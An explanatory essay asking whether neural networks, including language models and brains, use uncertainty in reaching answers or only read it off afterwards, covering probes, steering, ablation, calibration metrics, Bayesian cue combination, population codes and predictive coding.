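# Is Uncertainty Part of How Neural Networks Reason, or Read Off Afterwards?

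## What it means for a network to represent uncertainty

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Language models are neural networks that produce text. Suppose a user asks one for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" and adds that it is 70% sure. The 70% is its confidence, an estimate of the probability that this answer is correct. Researchers in neuroscience, philosophy and machine learning disagree about how the answer and the confidence are related.

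On the *integral view*, the network uses uncertainty in computing the answer "Canberra", so removing it would damage the answer. On the *separable view*, the network can reach "Canberra" without representing any uncertainty, and a later step works out the 70% or reads it off. A car has parts of both kinds. The oxygen sensor in the exhaust helps set the mix of fuel and air, so the engine runs badly if the sensor fails. The fuel gauge also gives drivers information they act on, but the engine runs just as well with the gauge unplugged.

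The difference matters for training. If a network computes its confidence only after reaching an answer, engineers can correct its overconfident reports without changing its answers. If it uses confidence to reach the answer, they may be unable to change one without affecting the other.

### What "unsure" can mean

The word "uncertainty" covers at least three things here, and a measurement of one easily passes for a measurement of another.

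Uncertainty can mean spread over the next word. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia could begin its reply with "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "It's Canberra". The probability of the first token is split three ways, so no token has a high probability, although all three replies name the same city. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mismatch in both directions with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On an opinion question, the model's token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single stance. On a maths question, its sampled answers agreed with one another but were wrong.

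Uncertainty about the world is a distribution over facts or events, such as 70% for Canberra, 25% for Sydney and 5% for Melbourne. Statisticians call it a posterior when it takes the available evidence into account. Token probabilities need not match this distribution. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) explains why with the example of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the correct output depends on the model's task. A model that imitates text will produce "heads" as often as the word appears in similar sentences, and language models favour "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin. A model rewarded for correct guesses should produce "heads" every time, because that is the best guess, so its token probability for "heads" should approach 100%. Only a model whose task is to state the probability of the event should output 60%.

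Another kind of uncertainty is doubt about one's own answer, which is confidence in the strict sense. Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and certainty*, define confidence as the probability that a decision is correct, and use "certainty" for all other distributions over sensory and cognitive variables. In the capital-city example above, the right confidence is 70% for the answer "Canberra", 25% for "Sydney" and 95% for "Canberra or Sydney", although the doubt about the world is the same in each case. An ideal reasoner's confidence would be the posterior probability of its answer, read from the distribution it already has. Much of the dispute is about whether networks get their confidence this way.

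The 70% in the model's reply is a *verbal confidence*, a level of confidence the model writes in words or numbers. It could reflect any of these three quantities, or none of them, for example if the model tends to write "70%" whatever the question.

### Decodable, used, needed

"Does the network represent uncertainty?" is too loose to test. (Neuroscientists have their own, stricter criteria for what counts as a neural representation of uncertainty.) Three narrower questions are easier to settle:

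- Is uncertainty *decodable*: can an outside observer recover it from the network's internal activity?
- Is it *used*: does the network's behaviour depend on that internal quantity?
- Is it *needed*: does performance on the task fail without it?

Uncertainty can fairly clearly be decoded from language models. Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from four successive points in a model's computation, whether its answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA were right. They did this for three models of seven or eight billion parameters. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the classifiers scored the right one higher roughly 87% to 91% of the time.

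That result leaves open whether the network uses the information, since an observer could read it from the network even if it had no effect on the network's output.

Showing that a network uses an uncertainty signal also doesn't show that it needs the signal to work out its answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed an internal confidence signal in a model that could abstain. The model abstained less often when they raised the signal and more often when they lowered it, so it uses confidence to decide whether to abstain. But a network could work out its answer first, then evaluate it, and abstain if the evaluation came out badly. Removing the evaluation would then disrupt abstention without changing any of the answers. The separable view is therefore compatible with a decodable signal that governs abstention,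 but not with the answers themselves getting worse when the uncertainty is removed, which is what the integral view predicts.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to control it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models and reports that studies still disagree about how good the models' confidence judgements are. Neither monitoring nor control covers "needed", because both apply to a thought process that is already running.

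### Reading and editing a network's activations

Testing these questions means looking inside, and most current language models share a design, the transformer, that makes this feasible. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector that is already there:

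new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. If a transformer carries its uncertainty from one layer to a later one, that uncertainty should be in the residual stream.

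A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum of the numbers, that researchers train to predict some property from these vectors. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but it may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A flexible enough probe can also compute the property from other features, or fit noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with those from random labels.

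In practice, there is a large gap between the information present in a network and the information it uses. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials where a model output the wrong candidate value. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which information affected a model's output by removing parts of its activations. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split its activations into thousands of components, called features, and ranked these both by their alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the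 answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%. On statements that had not been used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the features that ranked high only for the probe did have some effect. The study tested truth rather than uncertainty, but a confidence probe could likewise detect information that the model makes little use of.

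Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. It copies activations from the model's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, swapping activations from the parts of the image that held objects flipped predictions, although probes found little there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from those parts, but swapping their activations no longer changed the prediction. A probe's failure to find a quantity is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

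*Steering* tests whether the network uses a representation. The researcher adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream h, at some strength α, so that the network continues from h + αv. A common choice of v is the average activation on one kind of example minus the average on another, such as confident and hesitant trials. If behaviour shifts in the predicted direction, the vector has causal influence. The abstention experiment used this method. However, an added vector can disturb several features at once, or make the network process the input in a way it never does unaided. Steering is therefore less informative about how much the representation affects behaviour when no one intervenes.

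*Ablation* goes the other way and takes something out. If w is the direction that a probe found, the usual recipe subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along w:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The rest of the network then runs on what remains. This is the natural test of whether the information is "needed", but it can mislead. Barez and colleagues stress that unchanged performance does not establish that the information was unused. The network may have a second copy elsewhere, so a null result supports the separable view only if the experimenter has ruled out backups. If performance drops, the cut may have removed something else that shares the direction. The damage supports the integral view only if the cut removed uncertainty and little else. Removing a random direction of the same size is a minimum control.

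### Scoring stated confidence

The remaining tools score confidence estimates, whether taken from a probe, token probabilities or the model's own words, on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the observed frequency of right answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

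Take three models that give identical answers to ten trivia questions, seven right and three wrong, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Model | Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five answers (all right), 50% on five (two right) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 100% on the seven right, 99% on the three wrong | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

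*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Model A's stated confidence was 90% in one group, where all its answers were right, and 50% in the other, where 40% were right. Both gaps are 0.10, so its ECE is 0.10.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Model A's five confident answers contribute 0.01 each and its other five contribute 0.25 each. The total is 1.30, so its Brier score over the ten answers is 0.13.

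*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A's seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them and equal confidence in six, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86.

Model B's confidence is always 70%, which is also its average accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Its confidence therefore doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Model C follows an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its confidence perfectly separates errors from correct answers, but anyone who took "99%" at face value would be badly misled.

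The Brier score responds to both properties. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) splits the expected squared error into the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus discrimination, plus miscalibration. All three models get seven out of ten right, so the outcome term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. Model A's score is 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.13. Model B's discrimination and miscalibration are both zero, so its score is 0.21. Model C has the largest possible discrimination, 0.21, but its miscalibration is 0.29, so its score is also 0.29. *Calibeating* (2022) makes a similar point with two rain forecasters whose calibration scores are both zero but whose Brier scores differ.

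Calibration error ignores discrimination and, worse, can penalize a forecaster for reporting true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample. A forecaster who states each true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least one third, because almost no two forecasts are equal, so each is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, that is at least one third away. Sorting forecasts into wider bins reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Brier score does reward true probabilities, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, like model B, scores above zero.

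These numbers don't settle the dispute between the two views. The three models gave the same ten answers, so the table doesn't show whether confidence helped to produce them. Calibration can also be improved after a model has produced its probabilities. Shifting the probabilities without changing their order can lower ECE and leave AUROC unchanged, and Kumaran and colleagues rescaled their models' probabilities in a similar way before analysing them.

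AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task. A model with strong evidence for its right answers can more easily tell them from its errors, so a higher AUROC may reflect better answers rather than better self-assessment. Servajean and Servajean correct for this with a method from psychology. They estimate how well an ideal observer would have to perform the task to produce the observed confidence ratings, then divide that by the model's actual performance. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information available. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored below 1 on each of three tasks, though some of their scores came close.

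## The view that uncertainty sets the weights of inference

The case for the integral view begins with a problem that any animal with more than one sense has to solve. Suppose someone is trying to locate a dog barking behind a hedge. Hearing puts the dog 10 degrees to the right, with a variance of 4. Sight, through the gaps in the hedge, puts it 16 degrees to the right, with a variance of 1. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, the most probable direction x is the one that minimises

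(x − 10)²/4 + (x − 16)²/1

Dividing by the variance makes an error cost more when it contradicts the more reliable sense. The minimum is at 14.8 degrees. Averaging the two estimates gives the same answer if each has a weight proportional to its *precision*, the inverse of its variance. Hearing has a precision of 0.25 and sight a precision of 1, so hearing gets a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and sight gets 0.8:

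0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 = 14.8

Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a precision of 1.25 and a variance of 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either sense alone. A plain average would give 13 degrees with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using sight alone.

If sight were always four times as precise as hearing, an animal with fixed weights of 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for hearing would answer perfectly without representing how reliable either sense is. Evolution or training could have set those weights. Suppose, however, that half of the encounters happen at dusk, when the variance of sight rises to 16. The right weights at dusk are 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for hearing, which give a variance of 3.2. An animal that keeps its daytime weights gets a variance of 10.4, while relying on hearing alone would give 4. The best fixed compromise is a weight of 0.32 on sight, which gives an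 average variance of 2.72 over day and dusk, compared with 2.0 for an animal that adjusts its weights.

To adjust, the animal needs an internal state that varies with how reliable sight is at the moment and that changes how much sight counts. Defenders of the integral view think this state represents uncertainty, but critics answer that a network could learn to adjust without representing probabilities.

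### Sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people make this adjustment. Four observers judged the height of a horizontal bar about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror, and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back where the bar's edges should be. Ernst and Banks made the picture less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, using four levels of this noise.

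They first measured each sense alone. The observers' threshold for noticing a difference in height was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch. For sight, it was about 4% with a clean picture and 20% with the noisiest one. Precision is proportional to one over the threshold squared, so an ideal observer using both senses would give sight a weight of about 0.82 when the picture is clean and about 0.15 when it is noisiest.

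The observers then used both senses at once, and on many trials the seen and felt heights secretly differed by 3 or 6 mm. Suppose a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall. If an observer judges it to be as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, sight must have had a weight of five sixths. The weights for sight that Ernst and Banks measured this way fell as the noise rose, and stayed close to the predictions. The observers' thresholds with both senses together were also close to the theory's predictions, which are lower than the thresholds with either sense alone.

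The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so no fixed pair of weights could have produced this pattern. The observers must have set their weights within the one second that each bar was present. They also got no feedback, so they probably didn't learn the right weights by trial and error during the experiment. However, the experiment tested only four people, and the conflicts were never more than 11% of the height. Ernst and Banks thought the observers might have ignored one sense altogether if the conflicts had been larger.

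Ernst and Banks themselves described how the brain could weight sight and touch correctly without calculating variances. Suppose that one set of neurons responds to seen height and another to felt height, and that each neuron has a height it prefers. A noisier picture produces a wider hill of activity across the neurons. If the brain multiplies the two hills together point by point, the peak of the product lies nearer to the peak of the narrower hill. This gives each sense the right weight, and uncertainty still shapes the answer through the widths of the hills.

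### Adding up spikes

In *The Bayesian brain* (2004), Knill and Pouget proposed, based on behavioural findings like these, that the brain's neurons represent sensory information as probability distributions. They called this the *Bayesian coding hypothesis* and admitted that neurophysiological data on it were "almost non-existent".

Two years later Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed a mechanism, the *probabilistic population code*. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains that the mechanism starts from the fact that neurons are noisy. The same sight or sound produces a different pattern of spikes each time, so any given pattern could have come from several stimuli, some more likely than others. The pattern therefore already implies a distribution over stimuli.

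The simplest version assumes that spike counts follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random at a given average rate. Let neuron i produce f_i(s) spikes on average when the dog is in direction s, and let the neurons cover all directions evenly. The log-likelihood of direction s, given the observed spike counts r, is then

log p(r | s) = Σ r_i log f_i(s) + a constant

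Each spike is evidence for directions close to the one its neuron prefers. If every neuron's response falls off around its preferred direction as a bell curve with variance τ², the likelihood is also a bell curve. Its centre is the preferred direction of the neurons that fired, averaged over all the spikes. Its variance is τ² divided by the number of spikes, so the overall level of activity, or *gain*, encodes the precision.

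The dog behind the hedge shows how this does the weighting. Let τ² be 40. If hearing produces 10 spikes centred on 10 degrees, its variance is 40/10 = 4. If sight produces 40 spikes centred on 16 degrees, its variance is 40/40 = 1. Now let a further group of neurons add the two sets of spikes together, neuron by neuron. It receives 50 spikes, and their average is

(10 × 10 + 40 × 16)/50 = 14.8

with a variance of 40/50 = 0.8. That is the ideal answer, and the network has reached it by addition. Adding spike counts adds the log-likelihoods, which is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, and multiplying is what probability theory requires for independent evidence. At dusk, sight would produce only two or three spikes and would count for less, although no connection in the network had changed.

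The sceptic was therefore right that fixed connections can be enough, but only if the activity passing through them carries each sense's reliability. Here the same spikes carry both the estimate and its precision, so removing the precision must damage the answer. If the network rescaled sight and hearing to the same number of spikes before adding them, it would put the dog at 13 degrees, the unweighted average.

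Real neurons fit the theory only in part. Their spike counts also depend on factors such as contrast and attention, which the scheme can handle only if they raise the mean and variance of the counts in proportion. Echeveste and Lengyel report that experiments have confirmed the central prediction that a weighted sum of spike counts recovers the likelihood, even when one such factor varies. But the ratio of variance to mean is less stable than the theory assumes, and theoretical work suggests that a more realistic mix of factors can easily break the scheme.

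In a rival proposal, the *sampling code*, a population's activity at each moment is one draw from the distribution, so the variability of that activity over time represents the uncertainty. In another, the *distributed distributional code*, neurons represent the average values of many different functions of the unknown quantity. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), who are proponents of the competing codes, concede that the field has not agreed on which one the brain uses, and that it is often unclear whether data offered as evidence for one code rule out the others.

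They do agree on what would count as a representation. Haefner and colleagues require a mapping from neural activity to probability distributions, and later computations must follow the rules of probability under that mapping. This requirement is stricter than asking only that the brain use the signal somehow. It also rules out counting any decodable information as a representation, since applying Bayes' rule to the retina's output would already yield probabilities. The spike-adding network meets the requirement because its output is the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. A network whose responses merely became more cautious whenever activity was low might not meet it.

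### Precision in predictive processing

Population codes give uncertainty a role in how the brain combines evidence, and *predictive processing* extends that role to nearly everything the brain does. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) sets out the current form of this theory, in which the brain keeps a model of the world, uses it to predict its own sensory input, and revises its estimates when the predictions fail. Each level of the model predicts activity in the level below and receives the prediction errors in return.

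The quantity that the brain is supposed to minimise is *variational free energy*, an upper bound on how surprising its input is under its model. If all the noise follows bell curves, free energy comes down to squared errors multiplied by their precisions. For a single unknown direction x, it is (apart from constants)

F = ½ π_s (s − x)² + ½ π_m (m − x)² − ½ log π_s − ½ log π_m

Here s is the direction the senses report and m is the direction the brain expected, while π_s and π_m are their precisions. The brain lowers F by moving its estimate x downhill, in steps proportional to

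π_s (s − x) + π_m (m − x)

The senses pull the estimate towards s and the expectation pulls it towards m, each with a force equal to its error times its precision. Doubling the precision of the senses doubles their pull. The estimate comes to rest where the two pulls cancel:

x = m + [π_s/(π_s + π_m)] (s − m)

Engineers call the fraction in square brackets the *Kalman gain*, a term from a method for tracking moving objects with noisy instruments. If someone expects the dog at 10 degrees, with a variance of 4, and then sees it at 16 degrees, with a variance of 1, the gain is 0.8 and the new estimate is 14.8 degrees. The calculation is the same as before, with an expectation in place of hearing.

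In a hierarchy, F has one of these weighted errors for every level, and each level's estimate settles between the prediction from above and the errors from below. Precision determines how far each prediction or error moves an estimate. Without the logarithms in F, the brain could reduce every weighted error to zero by setting every precision to zero. With them, the precision that minimizes F is one over the average squared error, so a channel whose predictions keep failing loses influence. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of the field, stresses that the brain has to infer precisions from its data, and that it has to track the reliability of its senses separately from that of its own hypotheses.

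Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, proposed that attention is this process of inferring precision. They supported the idea with simulations of neurons, including some of attention to a place. In the Posner task, the standard experiment on this kind of attention, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, and people respond faster when it appears there. On Feldman and Friston's account, the cue raises the precision that the brain expects of signals from that place, so errors from there have more influence. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has defended this account, and Andy Clark has made precision central to his own version of predictive processing. The philosophers Ransom and Fazelpour describe its appeal as getting a theory of attention from a theory of perception without any additional machinery.

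If the account is right, precision should have a physical form. The usual candidate is the gain of the neurons that signal errors, meaning how strongly they respond to a given input. In *The functional anatomy of attention*, Brown and Friston (2013) compared models of magnetic recordings of brain activity during the Posner task, and found it almost certain that changes in the gain of these neurons contributed to the responses. The result fits the theory, which requires this gain to vary. It is harder to tell whether the gain represents precision, because other accounts of attention also hold that attention amplifies sensory responses.

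### Networks that leave precision out

If precision governs every update, predictive coding without it ought to work badly. Machine-learning researchers have tried this many times, though mostly not as a test. They use predictive coding networks as an alternative to backpropagation, the usual training method, which passes error signals from the output back through every layer. *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning* (van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek, 2024) gives the standard quantity that these networks minimise as a sum of squared errors, with no precision term. Friston and Parr complain that some treatments of predictive coding largely ignore precision, and these networks usually do.

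Small predictive coding networks can perform well without explicit precision weighting. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With five layers, standard predictive coding reached 88.0% accuracy, against 89.4% for backpropagation. This counts against the view that good answers always depend on explicit precision weighting. The result may be partly explained by the test images, because fixed weights suffice when reliability is constant, and benchmark photographs may not differ enough in clarity for fixed weights to reduce accuracy.

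With ten layers, the accuracy of standard predictive coding fell to 72.8%, while that of backpropagation rose to 92.2%. Qi and colleagues found that the errors near the output were orders of magnitude larger than those in the early layers, which therefore had little to learn from. To even out the errors, they used a "spiking" schedule, in which each layer's precision jumps when the error signal first reaches it, by a factor of 20 at a typical step size. This raised accuracy in the ten-layer network to 78.1%. A new rule for updating the connections reached 87.3% by itself, and the two together reached 92.1%. In a seven-layer network, the schedule alone slightly reduced accuracy.

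These precisions follow a schedule that Qi and colleagues wrote by hand. They are the same for a sharp photograph as for a blurred one, so they can't express uncertainty about either. The gains show that rescaling errors helps signals travel through a deep network, and that result doesn't depend on any claim about Bayesian inference.

Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters*, come much closer to the theory. Each unit in their network holds a precision as well as an estimate, and updates both in a single sweep, where standard predictive coding takes many small steps. A unit's new precision is its old one plus a contribution from the unit it predicts, and its estimate then moves by a version of the Kalman gain. They tested the network on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and measured the percentage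 that it classified correctly:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Backpropagation | Predictive coding, fixed precision | Predictive coding, updated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 128 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 87.4 | 59.3 | 86.4 |
| 8 | 128 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Updating precisions removed most of the performance loss caused by depth, though backpropagation still did slightly better in the deeper networks. With two small hidden layers, the new network also learned faster from single examples, did better with little data, and recovered sooner when Baskakovs and colleagues shuffled some of the labels partway through.

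Baskakovs and colleagues obtained the results in the table with the part of the system that lets errors change precision switched off. The precisions still built up during training, but they depended on the network's structure and not on how wrong its predictions were, so the table is not clear evidence for learned uncertainty. The new network also found its estimates differently from the standard one, so its better results can't be attributed to precision alone. When they did let errors change precision, on a small task of separating interlocking spirals, the errors passing between layers became more stable, but the version with fixed precision was still more accurate at a depth of 16 layers. They call the role of precision learning their most substantive open question.

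There is also a mismatch between these experiments and the integral view, which requires precision to affect how networks answer, not just how they learn. When a trained classifier of this kind is given a new picture, it has no correct label to reconcile with its predictions. Each layer can take exactly the value that the layer before predicts for it, so every error is zero, and multiplying zero by a precision changes nothing. As van Zwol and colleagues explain, such a network therefore gives its answers in the same way as an ordinary feedforward network. In the network of Baskakovs and colleagues, too, a prediction passes from layer to layer through the estimates alone.

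### Models that bet like people

Networks can also learn precision as part of their output. Suppose that for each input a network produces both an estimate μ and a variance σ², and that training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true value. This is the same bargain as in the free energy. A large variance makes errors cheap but raises the logarithm, so the network does best when its variance matches the squared error it should expect. If it usually misses by about 3 degrees on some kind of sound, the best variance for that sound is about 9. With the variance held constant, the formula reduces to ordinary squared error.

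Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, used a richer version of this objective to train a model to locate sounds. The model output a distribution with up to five peaks on a sphere around the listener's head. The training labels gave only each sound's true location, not the uncertainty about it. The model produced a narrow distribution near the right place for footsteps, which contain many frequencies, and a broad one for the beeping of a reversing truck, with one peak in front of the listener and another behind.

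People then located sounds from an array of loudspeakers and bet between 1 and 5 cents on each judgement. They bet more on bursts of noise, which are easy to locate, than on pure tones, which are hard. Govindarajan and colleagues converted the spread of the model's distribution into bets on the same scale, and across conditions these correlated with the human bets at 0.94. When the task was to say whether a sound came from in front or behind, the correlation was 0.95. Govindarajan and colleagues also used the model to pick twenty of 160 everyday sounds, ten for which its uncertainty was high and ten for which it was low. People bet less on the high-uncertainty sounds. A similar model for pitch also matched most of the human pattern.

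Govindarajan and colleagues tested whether people were betting on how spread out a sound seemed rather than on how sure they were of its location. They played noise from several adjacent loudspeakers at once. Listeners heard it as wider than a pure tone but still bet more on it.

The training objective mattered. Govindarajan and colleagues also trained the same architecture on the same data as a standard classifier, to pick the correct location out of 504 bins. That objective rewards putting all the probability on the correct bin, which encourages overconfidence. Across the three main localisation experiments, the classifier's confidence correlated with human bets at 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the model that learned a distribution over continuous locations. The gap in accuracy was smaller, at 0.84 compared with 0.89.

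These results are good evidence that people's confidence follows the real uncertainty of what they hear, even for everyday sounds, but weaker evidence that people use this uncertainty to work out where a sound is. In the simple formula above, the variance acts as a weight during training, because an error on a confusing sound moves the estimate less than the same error on a clear one. But after training, the network outputs the estimate and the variance together, and discarding the variance would not change the estimate.

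## The view that good decisions need no represented probabilities

A system can follow Bayes' rule without keeping track of any variance. The clearest case is the Kalman filter, the tracking method behind the Kalman gain. Suppose a filter follows a boat that drifts at random along a river. Between readings the boat moves by a random distance with a variance of 1, and each radar reading has an error with a variance of 2. The filter stores an estimate of the boat's position and a variance for that estimate. At each reading it first adds 1 to the variance, to allow for the drift, and then computes

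gain = variance / (variance + 2)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

new variance = (1 − gain) × variance

After one reading, the variance is 2. The gain is 0.6 at the second reading and 0.52 at the third, and it soon settles at 0.5. From then on, the variance is 2 just before each reading and 1 just after.

The gain depends only on the two noise levels and never on what the radar reports. An engineer who knows the noise levels can therefore work out the gain beforehand and reduce the program to one line:

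new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reading − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 10 metres and the radar reports 14, the new estimate is 12. Once the full filter's gain has settled, this program gives the same answers as the filter, and no method has a lower average squared error if the noise follows bell curves. The engineer had to think about variance to design the program, but the program itself doesn't store or calculate it.

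If fog raises the variance of the radar's errors to 6, the ideal gain falls to one third, and a filter that keeps using 0.5 has an average squared error of 2.33 instead of 2. As with the barking dog, a system needs to track reliability only if the noise changes, and even then it would lose little here by using a fixed gain. If long clear spells alternate with equally long foggy ones, a fixed gain of 0.39 has an average squared error of 1.56, compared with 1.5 for a filter that adjusts its gain.

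The engineer could remove even this loss by adding a fog detector that switches the gain between one half and one third. The program would then respond to reliability, but it's debatable whether a fog detector represents uncertainty. Much of the argument about brains is over cases like this.

### Behaving as if Bayesian

In his 2019 commentary *The Bayesian brain*, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev distinguishes two readings of Bayesian models. On the "as if" reading, the brain's responses merely match what Bayes' rule would produce. On the "realist" reading, the brain contains a prior (what it expected beforehand), a likelihood and a model of how the world causes its signals, and it combines them as the rule requires. Rahnev finds no direct evidence for the realist reading. Its defenders usually cite near-optimal behaviour, but experiments find suboptimal behaviour at least as often. Non-Bayesian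 algorithms can also produce optimal behaviour, a point Rahnev credits to Ma, who helped develop the population-code theory.

Even the match with behaviour may be weaker evidence than it seems. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting the prior, the likelihood or the penalties for error. For example, someone who tracks the boat through fog with a gain of 0.5 seems to be ignoring the fog, but a modeller can call this optimal by assuming the person believes that the boat drifts with a variance of 3, which makes 0.5 the ideal gain in fog. Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with accounts in which people use good rules of thumb, although the two make similar predictions.

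Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, and that those parts are less explicit. They also cited studies that compared Bayesian models with others, including one that used seven alternatives. Their main defence was that a Bayesian model describes the problem people are solving without specifying how they solve it, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of wings without describing muscle or bone. People might, for example, approximate Bayes' rule by remembering past events and giving more weight to those that resemble the present one, with the stored memories standing in for a prior and the resemblance for a likelihood.

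Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that researchers in practice still treat a model's success as evidence that people are optimal. But Griffiths and colleagues have already conceded the main point about whether uncertainty is integral to reasoning, because if a good Bayesian model makes no claim about mechanism, its success can't show that the mechanism uses uncertainty. They treat the brain's own code as a separate question and call the evidence there encouraging, because neurons combine signals from different senses and different moments in ways that take the signals' reliability into account.

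### Is perception probabilistic?

In *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (2018), the philosopher Ned Block extends the "as if" reading to that neural evidence. He asks why a vertical bar in plain view doesn't look tilted at all, even though neurons that prefer vertical bars also respond to bars tilted by as much as 30 degrees. Block suggests that groups of neurons compete until one interpretation wins, either by suppressing its rivals or by merging with them. The strongest group usually wins, but the competition need not represent probabilities, just as a wrestling match doesn't represent the odds even though the strongest wrestler usually wins.

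The best-known evidence against this view comes from van Bergen and colleagues (2015), who scanned people's brains while showing them tilted gratings. The researchers calculated a distribution over the possible tilts from the activity in each person's visual cortex. When the distribution was wider, people's reports of the tilt were more variable and more biased. Block replies that the width could equally well measure competition among the neurons, and that "monitoring uncertainty" and "monitoring competition" may describe the same process.

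Block draws a comparison with pea plants. Researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply. The plants grew more root in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful, but more in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. They responded to risk as a sensible forager would, although they have no nervous system.

Block also cites brain recordings from people with epilepsy, who judged whether noisy pictures showed faces or houses. Their choices depended on the evidence for both options, but their confidence depended only on the evidence for the option they chose. An ideal reasoner's confidence would depend on both, so these people were probably not deriving their confidence from a posterior.

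Philosophers also disagree about whether experience can be uncertain. In *Perceptual Confidence*, Morrison describes watching a distant figure who first looks as though he could be Isaac, then as though he probably is. Morrison thinks this growing confidence belongs to perception as well as belief, whereas Block attributes it to thought about what one sees. Siegel accepts that experiences may occasionally be uncertain but denies that they ever have the structure of probabilities. None of this bears directly on whether the brain computes with probabilities, since it could do so without those probabilities reaching consciousness.

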